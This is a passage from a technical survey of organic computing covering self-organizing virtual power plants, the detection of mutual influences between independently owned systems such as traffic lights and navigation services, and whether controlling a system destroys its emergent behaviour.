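In 2013, utilities scheduled only their large plants this way. Small plants fed in whatever they produced, and the large ones compensated, according to Steghöfer, Anders and colleagues (2013), in *A System of Systems Approach to the Evolutionary Transformation of Power Management*. By then Bavaria alone had more than 420,000 small plants. Scheduling them all centrally runs into the same exponential growth as allocating roles in the production cell. Fifty plants that can each be on or off have about 10¹⁵ combinations in a single time step. The central computer would also need a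 detailed model of every plant, which private owners may not want to disclose.

### How the groups form

Reif's group in Augsburg proposed a different structure in *Structuring and Controlling Distributed Power Sources by Autonomous Virtual Power Plants* (Anders, Siefert and colleagues, 2010). An autonomous virtual power plant (AVPP) is a self-organizing group of power plants that schedules its output as one unit. Software agents represent the plants and the group.

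A grouping algorithm divides the plants into AVPPs, each with a mix of energy sources and both reliable and unreliable forecasts. The algorithm spreads the unreliable plants across the groups instead of excluding them, as a trusted community would, because the electricity grid needs their power too. A group of only solar parks with poor forecasts could not compensate for its errors.

The algorithm works through local decisions. Steghöfer's team found that its groupings were within 10% of the quality of those produced by a particle swarm optimizer, a general-purpose search method. Later changes in the plants or their surroundings required only small, local regrouping.

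AVPPs can also contain other AVPPs. If an AVPP takes too long to collect data, calculate schedules and send them out, it splits its members into at least two groups and places a new AVPP over each. The time limit acts much like an invariant. If scheduling becomes very quick, an AVPP can dissolve itself and hand its plants to the AVPP above, which then has more plants to choose from. Utilities can fix parts of this hierarchy in advance to match their own organization.

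### Scheduling within a group

An AVPP that has models of its plants can use an ordinary solver. Schiendorfer, Anders and colleagues (2015), in *Abstraction of Heterogeneous Supplier Models in Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, have the solver minimize

α<sub>Δ</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> |Σ<sub>a</sub> S<sub>a,t</sub> − D<sub>t</sub>| + α<sub>Γ</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> κ<sub>a</sub>(S<sub>a,t</sub>)

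where S<sub>a,t</sub> is the output of plant a at time t, D<sub>t</sub> is the residual load and κ<sub>a</sub> is the plant's cost function. The first sum is the mismatch between supply and demand, and the second is the cost. The weight α<sub>Δ</sub> is high, so that the solver does not save money by leaving demand unmet.

If the owners want to keep their models private, the AVPP can hold an auction instead, as Anders, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013) proposed in *A Trust- and Cooperation-Based Solution of a Dynamic Resource Allocation Problem*:

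1. The AVPP announces how much load is still uncovered in each of the next few time steps.
2. Each controllable plant offers a series of outputs and a price.
3. The AVPP discards offers that would not reduce the gap enough, and accepts the one that closes the most of it per euro.
4. It subtracts the accepted output and repeats the auction until the gap is small enough or no useful offers remain.

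Both methods depend on the forecasts. Suppose an AVPP contains a solar park, a hydro plant that can produce up to 4 MW, and a more expensive biogas plant that can be off or produce 1 to 3 MW. Demand is 10 MW and the solar forecast is 5 MW, but the park has produced on average 1 MW less than forecast.

| | Forecast accepted as it is | Forecast discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected solar output | 5 MW | 4 MW |
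| Residual load | 5 MW | 6 MW |
| Hydro schedule | 4 MW | 4 MW |
| Biogas schedule | 1 MW | 2 MW |
| Total supply if the park produces 4 MW | 9 MW | 10 MW |

The AVPP can correct forecasts that are too high without identifying the cause, so the same correction works whether the panels are dirty or the owner exaggerates.

Anders and Steghöfer's team tested the auction on one simulated AVPP with ten controllable plants over two days. The residual load varied between 815 and 1,310 kW, and its forecasts had errors. One plant also misreported its output. When it committed to its maximum of 450 kW, it at first delivered 30% less. Over 500 runs, the average deviation from demand was 61.9 kW when the AVPP used all forecasts uncorrected and 17.2 kW when it corrected them. Costs were 1.2% above the optimum without corrections and 1.4% with them.

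The corrections applied to the load forecasts as well as to the unreliable plant, so not all of the improvement came from handling that plant better. But the AVPP did learn to schedule the plant well, tending to keep it near 225 kW, where its promises were accurate, although nobody had programmed it to. The plant earned only half as much as before, because Anders and colleagues had the AVPP charge for deviations and sometimes exclude unreliable plants from the auction.

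The AVPP took about 15 time steps, or almost four hours, to learn accurate expectations of the plant. When the plant's behaviour changed, the forecasts that the AVPP corrected from past experience were worse than the plant's own for about five steps.

Even a good schedule never matches demand exactly, so controllable plants also have to respond directly to changes in the grid's frequency. In one simulation that Steghöfer and colleagues describe, plants that coordinated these responses closely followed a realistic demand curve without any schedule. When plants responded without coordinating, their output sometimes oscillated.

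### Planning for several possible futures

Discounting a forecast by its average error can work poorly when the error varies. Suppose the solar forecast of 5 MW is exact half the time and 2 MW too high the other half. The average error is still 1 MW, but the discounted schedule always produces 1 MW too much or 1 MW too little. The AVPP would do better to run the biogas plant at 1 MW and keep its other 2 MW in reserve. This covers both cases, provided the plant can increase its output quickly enough.

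Anders, Siefert and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Scenarios*, developed a way to derive such alternatives from past errors. The AVPP records the sequence of errors in each forecast, sorts the errors into classes of similar size, and treats each distinct sequence of classes as a scenario. A scenario's probability is its share of the records. In their example, five forecasts of the residual load, each covering three time steps, produce four scenarios. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

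| Errors in steps 1, 2 and 3 | Records | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, +2, +2 MW | 2 | 40% |
| 0, +2, −4 MW | 1 | 20% |
| −2, −4, −4 MW | 1 | 20% |
| −2, 0, +2 MW | 1 | 20% |

The average of all 15 errors is about −0.3 MW, so correcting the forecast by that amount would hardly change it. The scenarios are more informative because they show that whenever the forecast was right in the first step, it was 2 MW too high in the second. Errors often persist or follow one another like this, for example when snow covers solar panels.

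The researchers tested the method on one simulated AVPP with a maximum load of 9,125 kW. Each forecast covered eight hours in 32 steps, and the AVPP used its last 50 records.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without correction | 629 kW | 707 kW |
| Correction by the average error | 189 kW | 273 kW |
| Scenarios, with error classes about 100 kW wide | 102 kW | 153 kW |

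The program generated errors that depended on earlier errors, which suits a method designed to exploit this dependence. With 32 steps and 183 classes, two records would rarely match exactly, so nearly every record was probably its own scenario. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from another part of the method, which selects the past records whose latest errors are most like the current ones.

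Anders and colleagues tested only prediction. The AVPP followed one likely scenario at a time and did not schedule any plants, so the experiment does not show how much reserve it would need to prepare for several scenarios. The group addressed scheduling under uncertainty in *Robust Scheduling in a Self-Organizing Hierarchy of Autonomous Virtual Power Plants* (Anders, Schiendorfer and colleagues, 2014).

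### Describing a group to the level above

An AVPP at a higher level must divide demand among the groups below it. If it used a full model of every plant, its problem would be as large as under central control. Each group therefore supplies a simplified, three-part description of what it can do, which Schiendorfer's team calls an abstraction.

The first lists the outputs the group can produce. Suppose plant A can be off or produce 1 to 4 MW, and plant B can be off or produce 7 to 10 MW. With both running, they produce 8 to 14 MW. After overlapping ranges are merged, the group's possible outputs are 0, 1 to 4, or 7 to 14 MW. The higher level can use this list to avoid requesting 5 MW, and it does not need information about which plant would deliver 8 MW.

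The second part accounts for how fast the plants can change their output. If A is off and needs one more step before it can start, and B is producing 8 MW and can change by 1 MW per step, the group can produce only 7 to 9 MW in the next step and 0, 1, or 7 to 11 MW in the step after that.

The third part estimates costs and possible changes in output by sampling. The group's software solves a series of small problems, such as finding the cheapest way to produce 8 MW, and joins the results with straight lines.

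These descriptions can be too optimistic. In the example, the group can produce 8 MW in the next step or 11 MW in the one after, but not both. Reaching 11 MW requires B to be at 9 MW already. The higher level may therefore assign a schedule that the group cannot carry out. In a test with 50 plants and one-minute steps, including the second part of the description reduced such mismatches by more than 90%.

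### Computing time and cost compared with a central solution

Schiendorfer and colleagues compared a hierarchy of AVPPs with a central solver that planned every plant at once. For each set size, they drew 50 sets of hydro, biofuel and gas plants based on data from Swabia in Bavaria, and scheduled each set over half a day in 15-minute steps. The table gives averages per time step.

| Plants | Central solver | Hierarchy | Extra cost of hierarchy |
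|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 0.11% |
| 100 | 3.3 s | 2.8 s | 0.11% |
| 400 | 23.2 s | 13.5 s | 0.14% |
| 700 | 65.7 s | 45.3 s | 1.05% |
| 900 | 109.0 s | 61.6 s | 0.76% |

The hierarchy was slower than the central solver for 50 plants and took 44 to 85% of its time for 100 or more. The paper's abstract gives a more favourable range of a third to a half. These times leave out most of the preparation of the group descriptions. With it included, computing half a day's schedules for 900 plants took 3,211 seconds with the hierarchy and 5,233 with the central solver.

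More detailed descriptions made the schedules cheaper but took longer to prepare. With 500 plants, raising the number of sampling points from 5 to 35 cut the extra cost from 1.11% to 0.09% and nearly quadrupled the computing time.

The small cost penalty is encouraging, but the central solver was fast enough at every size tested, needing less than two minutes of each 15-minute time step with 900 plants. Its solving time grew by a factor of about 3.5 when the number of plants doubled from 400 to 800. If that growth continued, it would need the full 15 minutes at roughly 3,000 plants. The argument for a hierarchy therefore depends on systems being much larger than those simulated, or on time steps being shorter.

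In an earlier simulation with 435 plants, Steghöfer's team measured a larger gain, from 3,624 milliseconds without a hierarchy to 925 with a single layer of AVPPs and 499 with nested ones. They counted only the slowest path from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom, because groups on different branches can calculate at the same time. Schiendorfer's team added up the time for all groups, as if one computer did all the work. The groups in the 435-plant test organized themselves, but the researchers reported no costs for it. In the cost comparison, the program assigned plants to groups at random and left out forecast errors, so the result of about 1% or less is weak evidence of what self-organization itself costs.

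### Commercial virtual power plants

Commercial virtual power plants also pool many small units, but usually control them differently. Next Kraftwerke, a German operator, defines a virtual power plant as a pool of producers, consumers and storage units under a common, centralized control system. That system forecasts, schedules and trades the pool's electricity. *Virtual power plants*, from the Cologne energy research institute EWI, describes such pools as linking scattered plants to the central electricity market.

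It is unclear whether any commercial operator used self-organizing groups in 2025 or 2026. Next Kraftwerke's definition instead describes a single system that controls the whole pool. Owners who join such a pool accept central control, which removes one of the Augsburg group's reasons for avoiding central control.

A large pool also has a statistical advantage because forecast errors cancel out more easily across thousands of plants, according to the trade-fair magazine polisMOBILITY. If 900 plants have independent errors of typically 10 kW each, their combined error is typically √900 × 10 = 300 kW. If an operator divides them into 25 groups of 36, each group has a typical error of 60 kW. Balancing each group separately would take about 1,500 kW of adjustments in total, five times as much. Pooling helps less with shared errors, such as those caused by unexpected fog over a whole region.

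AVPPs could recover some of this advantage by trading surpluses, and Steghöfer's team proposed internal markets for this. Balancing locally also reduces the need to transport electricity and can help with local voltage problems. Siefert extended the idea to consumers in *Selbst-organisiertes, trust-bewusstes Supply Demand Management in Smart Grids*, which combines AVPPs with self-organizing groups of electricity users. Bremer and Lehnhoff (2020) also addressed virtual power plants in a workshop paper on controlled self-organization.

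The use of AVPPs faces legal and economic obstacles as well as technical ones. In 2013, Steghöfer's team acknowledged that the grid lacked much of the necessary measuring equipment, that the law would have to change, and that many utilities had no business case for even starting development.

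## Integrating systems that were built independently

The plants in an AVPP may have different owners, but those owners have all joined one scheme and follow its schedules. Many other systems affect one another without such an agreement. Suppose drivers can reach a town centre by a main road or a side road, which meet at a junction. The city's organic traffic lights at the junction revise their signal plan every five minutes. A navigation company recommends one of the two roads to its customers. A charging company changes the price of electricity at its stations on the side road every hour. All three affect the queue at the junction, but the city wants short delays for everyone, the navigation company wants fast trips for its customers, and the charging company wants to sell electricity.

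A single observer and controller supervising all three would need data from each system and the right to change its settings. The city has neither, and the three owners share no objective function. Even if they agreed on one, the supervisor's model would soon be out of date, because the navigation company may release new software every two weeks while the city keeps its signal software for years.

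### Interwoven systems

Researchers use the term "interwoven systems" for independently built and owned systems that influence one another at runtime, intentionally or not. Tomforde, Hähner and Sick (2014) devoted the article *Interwoven Systems* to them. *An Organic Computing Perspective on Self-Improving System Interweaving at Runtime* (Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues, 2016) lists four properties of these systems. They have interactions that nobody defined at design time, they are of different kinds or belong to different authorities, their behaviour is only partly predictable, and they have to meet deadlines. Engineers already used the term "system of systems" for large combinations of this sort, but those usually have a specified purpose, while interwoven systems can form almost by accident and may have no single authority over them.

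Systems that were not designed to interact can still disrupt each other when they share computers, as an outage of the telephone service Skype showed in 2007. A Windows update restarted a huge number of computers at about the same time. Skype's network ran partly on its users' own machines, so it lost capacity just as the restarted computers flooded it with log-in requests. The service was down for about two days.

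The proposed remedy is self-integration. *Self-improving System Integration*, a December 2020 review by Bellman, Botev and colleagues, defines this as a continuing process in which systems link themselves to one another to achieve their goals. The review distinguishes explicit integration, which has a purpose, from implicit integration, which happens because systems share surroundings. The traffic lights and the navigation service are implicitly integrated as soon as both are in use. Self-integration would let them detect this and act on it.

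### Discovering the other systems

A system first has to find out which others might affect it. Bellman, Botev and colleagues (2018), in an earlier article also titled *Self-improving System Integration*, called these its "neighbours" and proposed that every system keep a list of them. A navigation company's computers can be neighbours of the junction even if they are on another continent. Systems could find one another by broadcasting messages, as mobile radio devices already do, and then exchange descriptions of what they can do.

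This works only for systems that respond and share a common vocabulary. Bellman and colleagues pointed out that the vocabulary has to change when new kinds of behaviour emerge, and that researchers had not studied this adequately. For now, a city engineer would probably have to add the navigation company to the list by hand.

### Detecting a hidden influence

A known neighbour may have no influence on a system. *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner, 2019) presents a statistical test for whether it does. The test requires each system to receive a reward, as XCS does.

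1. The system records its own settings and reward in every time step.
2. It exchanges settings with the other systems.
3. It calculates how strongly its reward depends on each of their settings.
4. It compares the result with a baseline, such as the score of an imaginary system that has the same possible settings but no effect.
5. If a real system scores clearly higher, the learning algorithm takes that system's setting into account.

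Rudolph and colleagues compared several measures of dependence. The ordinary correlation coefficient is quick to calculate but detects only straight-line relationships. If delays are shortest when drivers split evenly between two roads, and rise equally as the split shifts either way, the coefficient may be close to zero even though the split strongly affects delays. Mutual information can detect any kind of dependence. No measure was best in every test, so they suggested starting with those that are quick to calculate and adding others if necessary.

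Even mutual information can miss an obvious influence if the system leaves its own settings out of the calculation. The following invented figures cover 100 five-minute intervals at the junction.

| Road the lights favour | Road the navigation service recommends | Intervals | Intervals with a short queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Main | 25 | 20 |
| Main | Side | 25 | 5 |
| Side | Main | 25 | 5 |
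| Side | Side | 25 | 20 |

The queue is usually short when the lights favour the recommended road. If the junction calculates the mutual information between the recommendation and the queue without accounting for its own plan, the result is 0, because the queue is short in 25 of 50 intervals whichever road the service recommends. If it does the calculation separately for each of its plans, the queue is short in 20 of 25 intervals under one recommendation and 5 of 25 under the other, and the result is 0.28 bits. *Mutual Influences in Interwoven Systems and their detection in the context of organic computing* (Mumbuveetil Sasankan, 2018) works through a simpler case in which matching settings always give the better result.

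Dividing the data this way requires more observations as the number of settings grows. Rudolph and colleagues split the range of each setting in half. Accounting for five other settings therefore creates 2⁵ = 32 groups, so 3,200 observations leave only about 100 in each.

### What the experiments showed

Rudolph and colleagues began with two simulated robots that can move a box only if both push. They counted a detection as correct if a measure scored the real partner higher than an imaginary robot. After 40 steps, all but one of the measures were correct in all 100 runs. They then gave the robots a two-man saw, which moves only if one pushes while the other pulls. When the measures did not account for the robot's own action, they were correct in only 30 to 50% of runs. When they did, detection was almost perfect after 30 steps.

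They also simulated three cameras that could turn, tilt and zoom. Cameras earned a reward for every object that at least two of them observed at once, but only two cameras had overlapping views. When objects passed through a limited area between those two, most measures identified the right partner within a few hundred steps. When objects appeared all around them, the measures did not detect the influence of the partner's direction within 2,000 steps. Dividing the data into 32 groups solved the problem.

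These tests are good evidence that the method can detect an immediate influence between two systems. Delayed influences are harder to detect. If drivers need ten minutes to reach the junction, the junction has to compare each recommendation with the queue two intervals later. Influences that appear only when several systems act together are also harder to detect. In Mumbuveetil Sasankan's example, two robot arms must both hold a workpiece while a third drills it, and observing each arm separately doesn't reveal the influence.

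### False influences

Two systems can appear to influence each other because they change at the same time. Suppose system A receives a reward of 0.5 in one setting and 0.8 in the other, and system B happens to switch whenever A does. A's reward then rises and falls with B's setting, although B has no effect. Calculating B's influence separately for each of A's settings removes this error, but not an error caused by something outside both systems. If charging prices fall every night, when the roads are empty, low prices will seem to shorten queues. To check, the city would have to compare nights with other nights, or persuade the charging company to vary its prices at random.

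The early camera tests were easy because every camera chose its settings at random, whereas a working controller mostly repeats what has worked before. Rudolph and colleagues therefore tested cameras that learned from reward and gradually made fewer random choices. Detection of the partner's direction was reliable as long as at least about two thirds of the actions were random. Below that, some measures were correct only about 80% of the time, though one form of mutual information still worked perfectly. Detection of the zoom became unreliable.

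No city would let traffic lights choose two thirds of their plans at random. Rudolph and colleagues suggest leaving deliberate actions out of the calculation until the remaining sample is random enough, but this takes time. If 5% of the junction's choices are random, 1,000 intervals contain 50 random choices, enough for a usable sample of 75 in which two thirds are random. The smaller of the two sample sizes in their largest camera test was 3,000. Collecting that many usable observations at five minutes per interval would take more than four months, and the navigation company may have changed its software several times by then. Prothmann's controller would supply no random choices, because it always chooses the best-rated plan.

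### Modelling the influence and adapting to it

Once a system has detected an influence, it can add the other system's setting to its own description of the situation. The junction would then distinguish "heavy traffic, main road recommended" from "heavy traffic, side road recommended". It would copy what it has learned about heavy traffic to both, then correct each from experience. If the influence turned out not to exist, the junction would merge the two again by averaging their values. To limit such mistakes, Rudolph and colleagues added only the highest-ranked setting after each calculation, and only if it exceeded the baseline by a certain factor.

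They tested this on six simulated cameras, with overlapping views between five pairs. Cameras that learned independently reached an average reward of about 2, while those that detected and accounted for influences reached more than 3. In one run they examined, the links the cameras formed matched the real overlaps. In the earlier three-camera layout, cameras that had to discover the influence learned more slowly than cameras that had the information from the start, but eventually did about as well.

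With n systems and k settings each, a full round of the method takes up to n(n − 1)k calculations, which is 90 for the six cameras but 29,700 for 100 similar ones. The systems can spread this work out by examining one neighbour at a time. They also have to avoid waiting for one another in a circle. For example, if the lights wait for the navigation service's latest recommendation while the service waits for the lights' latest signal plan, neither will act.

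The larger obstacle may be that the company has to disclose its recommendations. The city could instead send its delay figures to the company and let the company calculate the influence, but then the city has to trust the answer. This raises the same problems as trust between strangers in a computing grid.

The junction also learns only which plan works best with each recommendation, not why the company makes that recommendation or how it will respond to a new plan. In a 2020 review, Kirstie Bellman and colleagues said that researchers had not yet studied how to infer another system's goals from its actions. Bellman and Christopher Landauer have long worked on an alternative called "Wrappings", in which the system has explicit descriptions of its components and how they connect. A related service, the "Brain Patch", would help integrate older systems that lack such descriptions. Researchers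 have tried the approach only in small testbeds.

### Negotiating and checking the result

If the navigation service's recommendations send heavy traffic past a school, adapting to them may not be enough, and the city then has to negotiate. Bellman and colleagues proposed giving each system a model of itself that lists which settings it can compromise on and which it must protect. The city might offer longer green phases on the main road, but never shorter crossing times for pedestrians. In return, the company might stop recommending the side road during school hours.

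This part is mostly a research agenda. The 2020 review sets milestones for systems that can reason about several parties' goals, relax their requirements and reach a common plan. It also warns that each party negotiates with partial information, so the outcome will usually be worse than one engineers could find in months of study. For critical systems, the review says people might need to stay involved.

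Once the systems are connected, each owner has to check whether the arrangement works. Bellman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that every system should still perform its most important functions, suffer no harm and have a chance of benefiting. Here the city would check delays, the navigation company would check its customers' travel times, and the charging company would check its sales. The three results may conflict, and there is no agreed way to combine them. The 2020 review found that most studies judged integration qualitatively, and it called for benchmarks. A system may also do better by disconnecting, but the reviewers knew of no work in their field that had tested this.

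### When both systems adapt

Eckl (2018) warns in *Organic Computing as Chance for Interwoven Systems* that one system's adaptation can force others to adapt, which can lead to oscillation. This can happen at the junction even if both systems follow sensible rules, for example if the lights favour the road that was busier in the last interval and the navigation service recommends the road that was quieter.

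| Interval | Recommended road | Road the lights favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main | Side |
| 2 | Side | Main |
| 3 | Main | Side |

The lights always favour the wrong road. In the earlier figures, this combination gives a short queue only 20% of the time. The junction's influence test would not help, because the recommendation never varies under any given plan, so the calculated dependence is 0.

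Making one system change more slowly than the other can solve the problem. If the service changed its recommendation only every half hour, the lights would be wrong for five minutes and right for the next 25, and the queue would be short 70% of the time. But someone has to decide which system should slow down, and no one has authority over both.

Deciding who is responsible for the queues is just as hard. Both systems worked as their owners intended, and either owner could have prevented the oscillation. A high dependence score would show that the recommendations matter, but not that the company is at fault. Investigators would need records from both owners, who often do not share them.

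Sometimes the cause of a problem is not on any system's list of neighbours. Bellman and colleagues describe a testbed at Cal Poly Pomona, a Californian university, where robotic cars sometimes tracked a ball well and sometimes badly. The developers eventually realized that wind, which none of the sensors could measure, was moving the ball. The 2020 review raises the possibility that a system that cannot identify a cause might develop "superstition" and respond to something irrelevant. For example, a junction might keep adjusting to the navigation service when cheap charging is causing the queue.

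### How far the research has got

Much of this work comes from a series of workshops on self-improving system integration (SISSY), which began in London in 2014. For their 2020 review, Bellman and colleagues searched ten conferences, workshops and journals, found 187 papers and selected 82. Most dealt with adaptation, resilience, or ways of describing and connecting systems. The reviewers were surprised that few used learning to improve integration over time, although this is the field's stated aim. They cited influence detection as one exception but said it needed to become much faster.

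The twelfth workshop, SISSY (2025) in Tokyo, had 12 papers on its programme. The organizers labelled six of them "vision", five "research" and one "experience". The vision papers included a design for a fleet of autonomous water taxis and a discussion of how systems could progress from being integrated to cooperating. According to the call for papers, the wider field lacks scalable methods for quickly proving that new combinations of systems work correctly. Bellman and colleagues described the same gap in almost the same words in 2018. Organizers often reuse such texts, so the repeated wording is only weak evidence that the gap remains.

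## Judging whether control has destroyed the emergence

A critic could object that even if an observer and controller can break up a cluster or shorten a queue, nothing emergent is left afterwards. Suppose emergence is behaviour that nobody designed and nobody can predict. A controller has to predict a pattern well enough to steer it, so any pattern it can control is not emergent. "Controlled emergence" would then be a contradiction, and a supervised swarm would be an ordinary controlled machine with more parts.

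Like Schmeck, Dittrich and Kreyssig (2011) granted that the idea sounds like a contradiction. In *Emergent Control*, they called it paradoxical to want control over a system that also has to organize itself. The critic's definition also appears in published work. Richter quotes a journal on complexity in organizations that describes emergent patterns as seemingly unpredictable and impossible to deduce from the components.

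### Does emergence have to be unpredictable?

*Self-Organizing Systems* points out that if emergence is defined as surprise, it measures the observer's ignorance. By that definition, an ant trail would stop being emergent once a biologist understood how ants lay it.

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) proposed a definition of emergence that does not depend on what anyone knows. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules of the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to work through every step.

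Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can work out without running the game that it will have moved 250,000 cells after a million steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run the game.

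Under this definition, a pattern is still emergent if a controller predicts it, as long as the controller does so by simulation, as level 2 of an organic controller often does. Interventions do not rule out emergence either, because Bedau's external conditions include anything outside the system that affects its parts, such as a noise that scatters a flock.

Bedau's definition of weak emergence is in some respects stricter than the one engineers use. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* distinguishes three kinds of emergence. Nominal emergence covers any property that a whole can have and its parts cannot, such as the roundness of a circle made of points. Weak emergence also requires that the property have no simple derivation. Strong emergence requires that the whole have causal powers that its parts cannot explain, and Bedau sees no evidence that science needs it. Müller-Schloer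 used the resonant frequency of a circuit to illustrate emergence, but under Bedau's scheme it is only nominally emergent, because it can be calculated from the values of the coil and the capacitor with a short formula.

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that an emergent state must be both unpredictable without simulation and compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full list of its details can capture it. This would exclude a patternless scatter of robots, even if only a simulation could have predicted it.

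Engineers would find either version hard to apply, since they can seldom prove that no shortcut exists. Bedau's definition also answers only half of the objection. If a central program used a complicated procedure to assign every robot its route, the resulting traffic pattern might be predictable only by simulation, even though the robots had not organized it themselves.

It therefore helps to check for emergence and self-organization separately. De Wolf and Holvoet (2004) argue in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* that the two concepts emphasize different properties of a system and that each can occur without the other. The pressure of a gas, for example, emerges from the collisions of its molecules, but the gas does not organize itself. A factory cell that reassigns its robots' jobs after a breakdown does change its own organization, but if a central solver chooses the new jobs, no pattern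 has emerged from the robots' interactions.

### Limits that leave a choice open

An invariant, like the one for the production cell, rules out some outcomes and leaves the rest open, and engineers can measure the remaining choice in bits. Suppose three robots can each do any one of three steps, which gives 27 possible allocations. If the designer requires only that every step is covered, six remain. Choosing one of 27 equally likely options takes log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits of information, and choosing one of six takes 2.58. The designer has therefore supplied 2.17 bits, and the system supplies the other 2.58.

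If the designer also specifies that robot A inserts and robot B drills, only one allocation is left, and the critic would be right that control has destroyed the emergence in that system. Whether limits have replaced self-organization thus depends on how many acceptable states they leave, and whether the parts or a central component chooses among them.

The demand that nobody designed the behaviour is harder to meet but less reasonable. According to PosoMAS's *Concept* page on self-organization, the structure that forms within such a system usually results from an algorithm that somebody designed for the purpose. The designer leaves the particular structure open.

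### Control that arises from the parts

Dittrich and Kreyssig went further and removed the supervisor's feedback loop. In their scheme, a "macro-to-micro translator" converts the user's goal for the whole system into local rules for the parts. Nothing measures the quantity the user wants to control. The parts follow their rules, and their combined behaviour produces the right value.

Their simplest example keeps the number of objects in a container at a target x<sub>r</sub>. A conventional feedback controller counts the objects, x, and adds or removes some in proportion to the error, so the number changes at the rate

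dx/dt = k(x<sub>r</sub> − x)

In the emergent version, new objects appear at a constant rate kx<sub>r</sub> and each existing object vanishes with probability k per unit of time. The number then changes at the rate kx<sub>r</sub> − kx, which is the same equation.

Suppose the target is 100 and k is 0.1. If there are 150 objects, the feedback controller counts them and removes 5. In the emergent version, about 15 objects vanish and 10 appear, so the number also falls by about 5. No part of the emergent system counts the objects, but it makes about 25 changes instead of 5.

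Dittrich and Kreyssig compared emergent control with feedback control on a simulated grid of 10,000 fields, first with a target of 2,500 molecules and then with 5,000. Emergent control reached both targets quickly and almost exactly, but required much more effort. Feedback control took at least 20 steps to get reasonably close to the first target and kept oscillating around it, then oscillated even more around the second. They concluded that feedback control tends to require less effort but is prone to instability in large, decentralized systems.

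The test exaggerates both differences. With k set to 1, the emergent version erased every molecule at every step and refilled the grid, which explains both its accuracy and the amount of work it required. The feedback version added molecules on one side of the grid and counted them across the rest, so new molecules had to drift over before they were counted. This delay probably caused the oscillation. The researchers also left out the work of counting, which only the feedback version has to do. They admitted that their quantitative analysis was not yet convincing.

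Their other example is a better answer to the critic. It starts with a population of numbers. At each step, the program picks three at random, copies the one farthest from their average with a small random change, and replaces a randomly chosen member of the population with the copy. Clusters of similar numbers form, although no rule mentions clusters. The number of clusters depends on the size of the population, but nobody has a formula for the relationship. Dittrich and Kreyssig therefore simulated populations of different sizes and recorded how many clusters formed in each. A user who wants three clusters can look up the population size that produces them.

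As far as anyone knows, the number of clusters can be found only by simulation, so it fits Bedau's definition of weak emergence. The user still controls it, so control and emergence don't contradict each other in this case. Controlling the number with ordinary feedback would be hard, because a controller could easily count the clusters but would have no obvious way to add one.

The weakness of emergent control is that it does not correct itself at the level of the whole system. If a disturbance changes the relationship between population size and the number of clusters, the system will settle on the wrong number and stay there until a user notices. Dittrich and Kreyssig also warned that in a real distributed system the new rules would not reach every part at once, which could cause oscillation or chaos. They suggested combining their approach with an observer and controller.

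### Counting the bits from inside and outside

Schmeck proposed a numerical test in the 2008 talk, and *Special Issue on Organic Computing* introduces a later journal version of this work. It compares the information needed to configure a system internally with the information that people supply from outside. The static degree of autonomy is

α = (V<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>e</sub>)/V<sub>i</sub>

where V<sub>i</sub> is the logarithm of the number of internal configurations and V<sub>e</sub> is the logarithm of the number of settings available to an outside user. Ten junctions with eight signal plans each, where an operator sets only a preference for the main or the side road, have a V<sub>i</sub> of 30 bits and a V<sub>e</sub> of 10, so α is 0.67. At α = 1 people have no control at all. The value can even be negative, if the control system has more settings than the equipment it is meant to simplify.

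The static degree describes what people could do. The dynamic degree describes what they actually do between times t₁ and t₂:

β = ∫(v<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>e</sub>) dt / ∫v<sub>i</sub> dt

Here v<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>e</sub> are the bits of internal and external control action at each moment. If the ten junctions choose new plans every five minutes, they use 12 × 30 = 360 bits an hour.

| What the operator does in an hour | Bits from outside | β |
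|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sets all ten preferences twice | 20 | 0.94 |
| Sets all ten preferences every five minutes | 120 | 0.67 |
| Chooses every plan | 360 | 0.00 |

According to Schmeck, a self-organizing system allows controlled self-organization if its static degree (α) is low and its dynamic degree (β) is high, meaning that people can change a great deal but rarely need to. If the operator may also override any signal plan, V<sub>e</sub> rises to about 30 bits and α falls to about 0, but β stays at 0.94 as long as the operator only sets the preferences twice. Schmeck gave no thresholds for "low" and "high".

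### What the bits leave out

A short command can matter more than hundreds of bits of routine adjustment. Suppose the operator switches all ten junctions to flashing amber halfway through the hour. The command takes one bit. The junctions have already used 180 bits by then and use none afterwards, so β is 179/180, or 0.994, even though the operator has ended the self-organization. A change of objective takes just as few bits and can affect every later plan. To measure this influence, engineers would have to compare what the system does with and without the command, which usually requires a simulation.

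Decisions made before t₁ do not count either. A designer could fix almost everything in advance and leave the junctions a choice between two nearly identical plans, and β would still be 1 if nobody intervened. The number of bits also does not indicate whether any order results. Agents that choose at random use as many bits as agents that coordinate, so the test should be combined with a measure of order, such as the entropy scores.

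The critic's more basic objection is that the test measures independence from people, not from the supervisor. Schmeck uses "outside" to mean the human user and counts the observer and controller as part of the system. One central computer that set every plan at every junction would therefore get the same α and β as ten junctions that chose their own plans.

Schmeck dealt with this by also counting controllers. If a system has m elements and k controllers, its degree of self-organization is k:m. It is strongly self-organized if k is at least m, and weakly self-organized if it has only one controller. But this ratio doesn't measure how much each controller decides. Another solution is to keep the formula for β and move the boundary, so that the supervisor's commands count as coming from outside.

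### The flock and the traffic network

With the boundary moved, the simulated chickens still look almost fully autonomous. In each tick, each of the 40 birds can move to one of eight cells or stay put. That choice takes at most 3.17 bits per bird, or 127 bits for the flock. The learning controller chose among 15 signals, which takes 3.9 bits. If a signal lasts seven ticks, the flock's moves take up to 888 bits in that time, and β is about 0.996.

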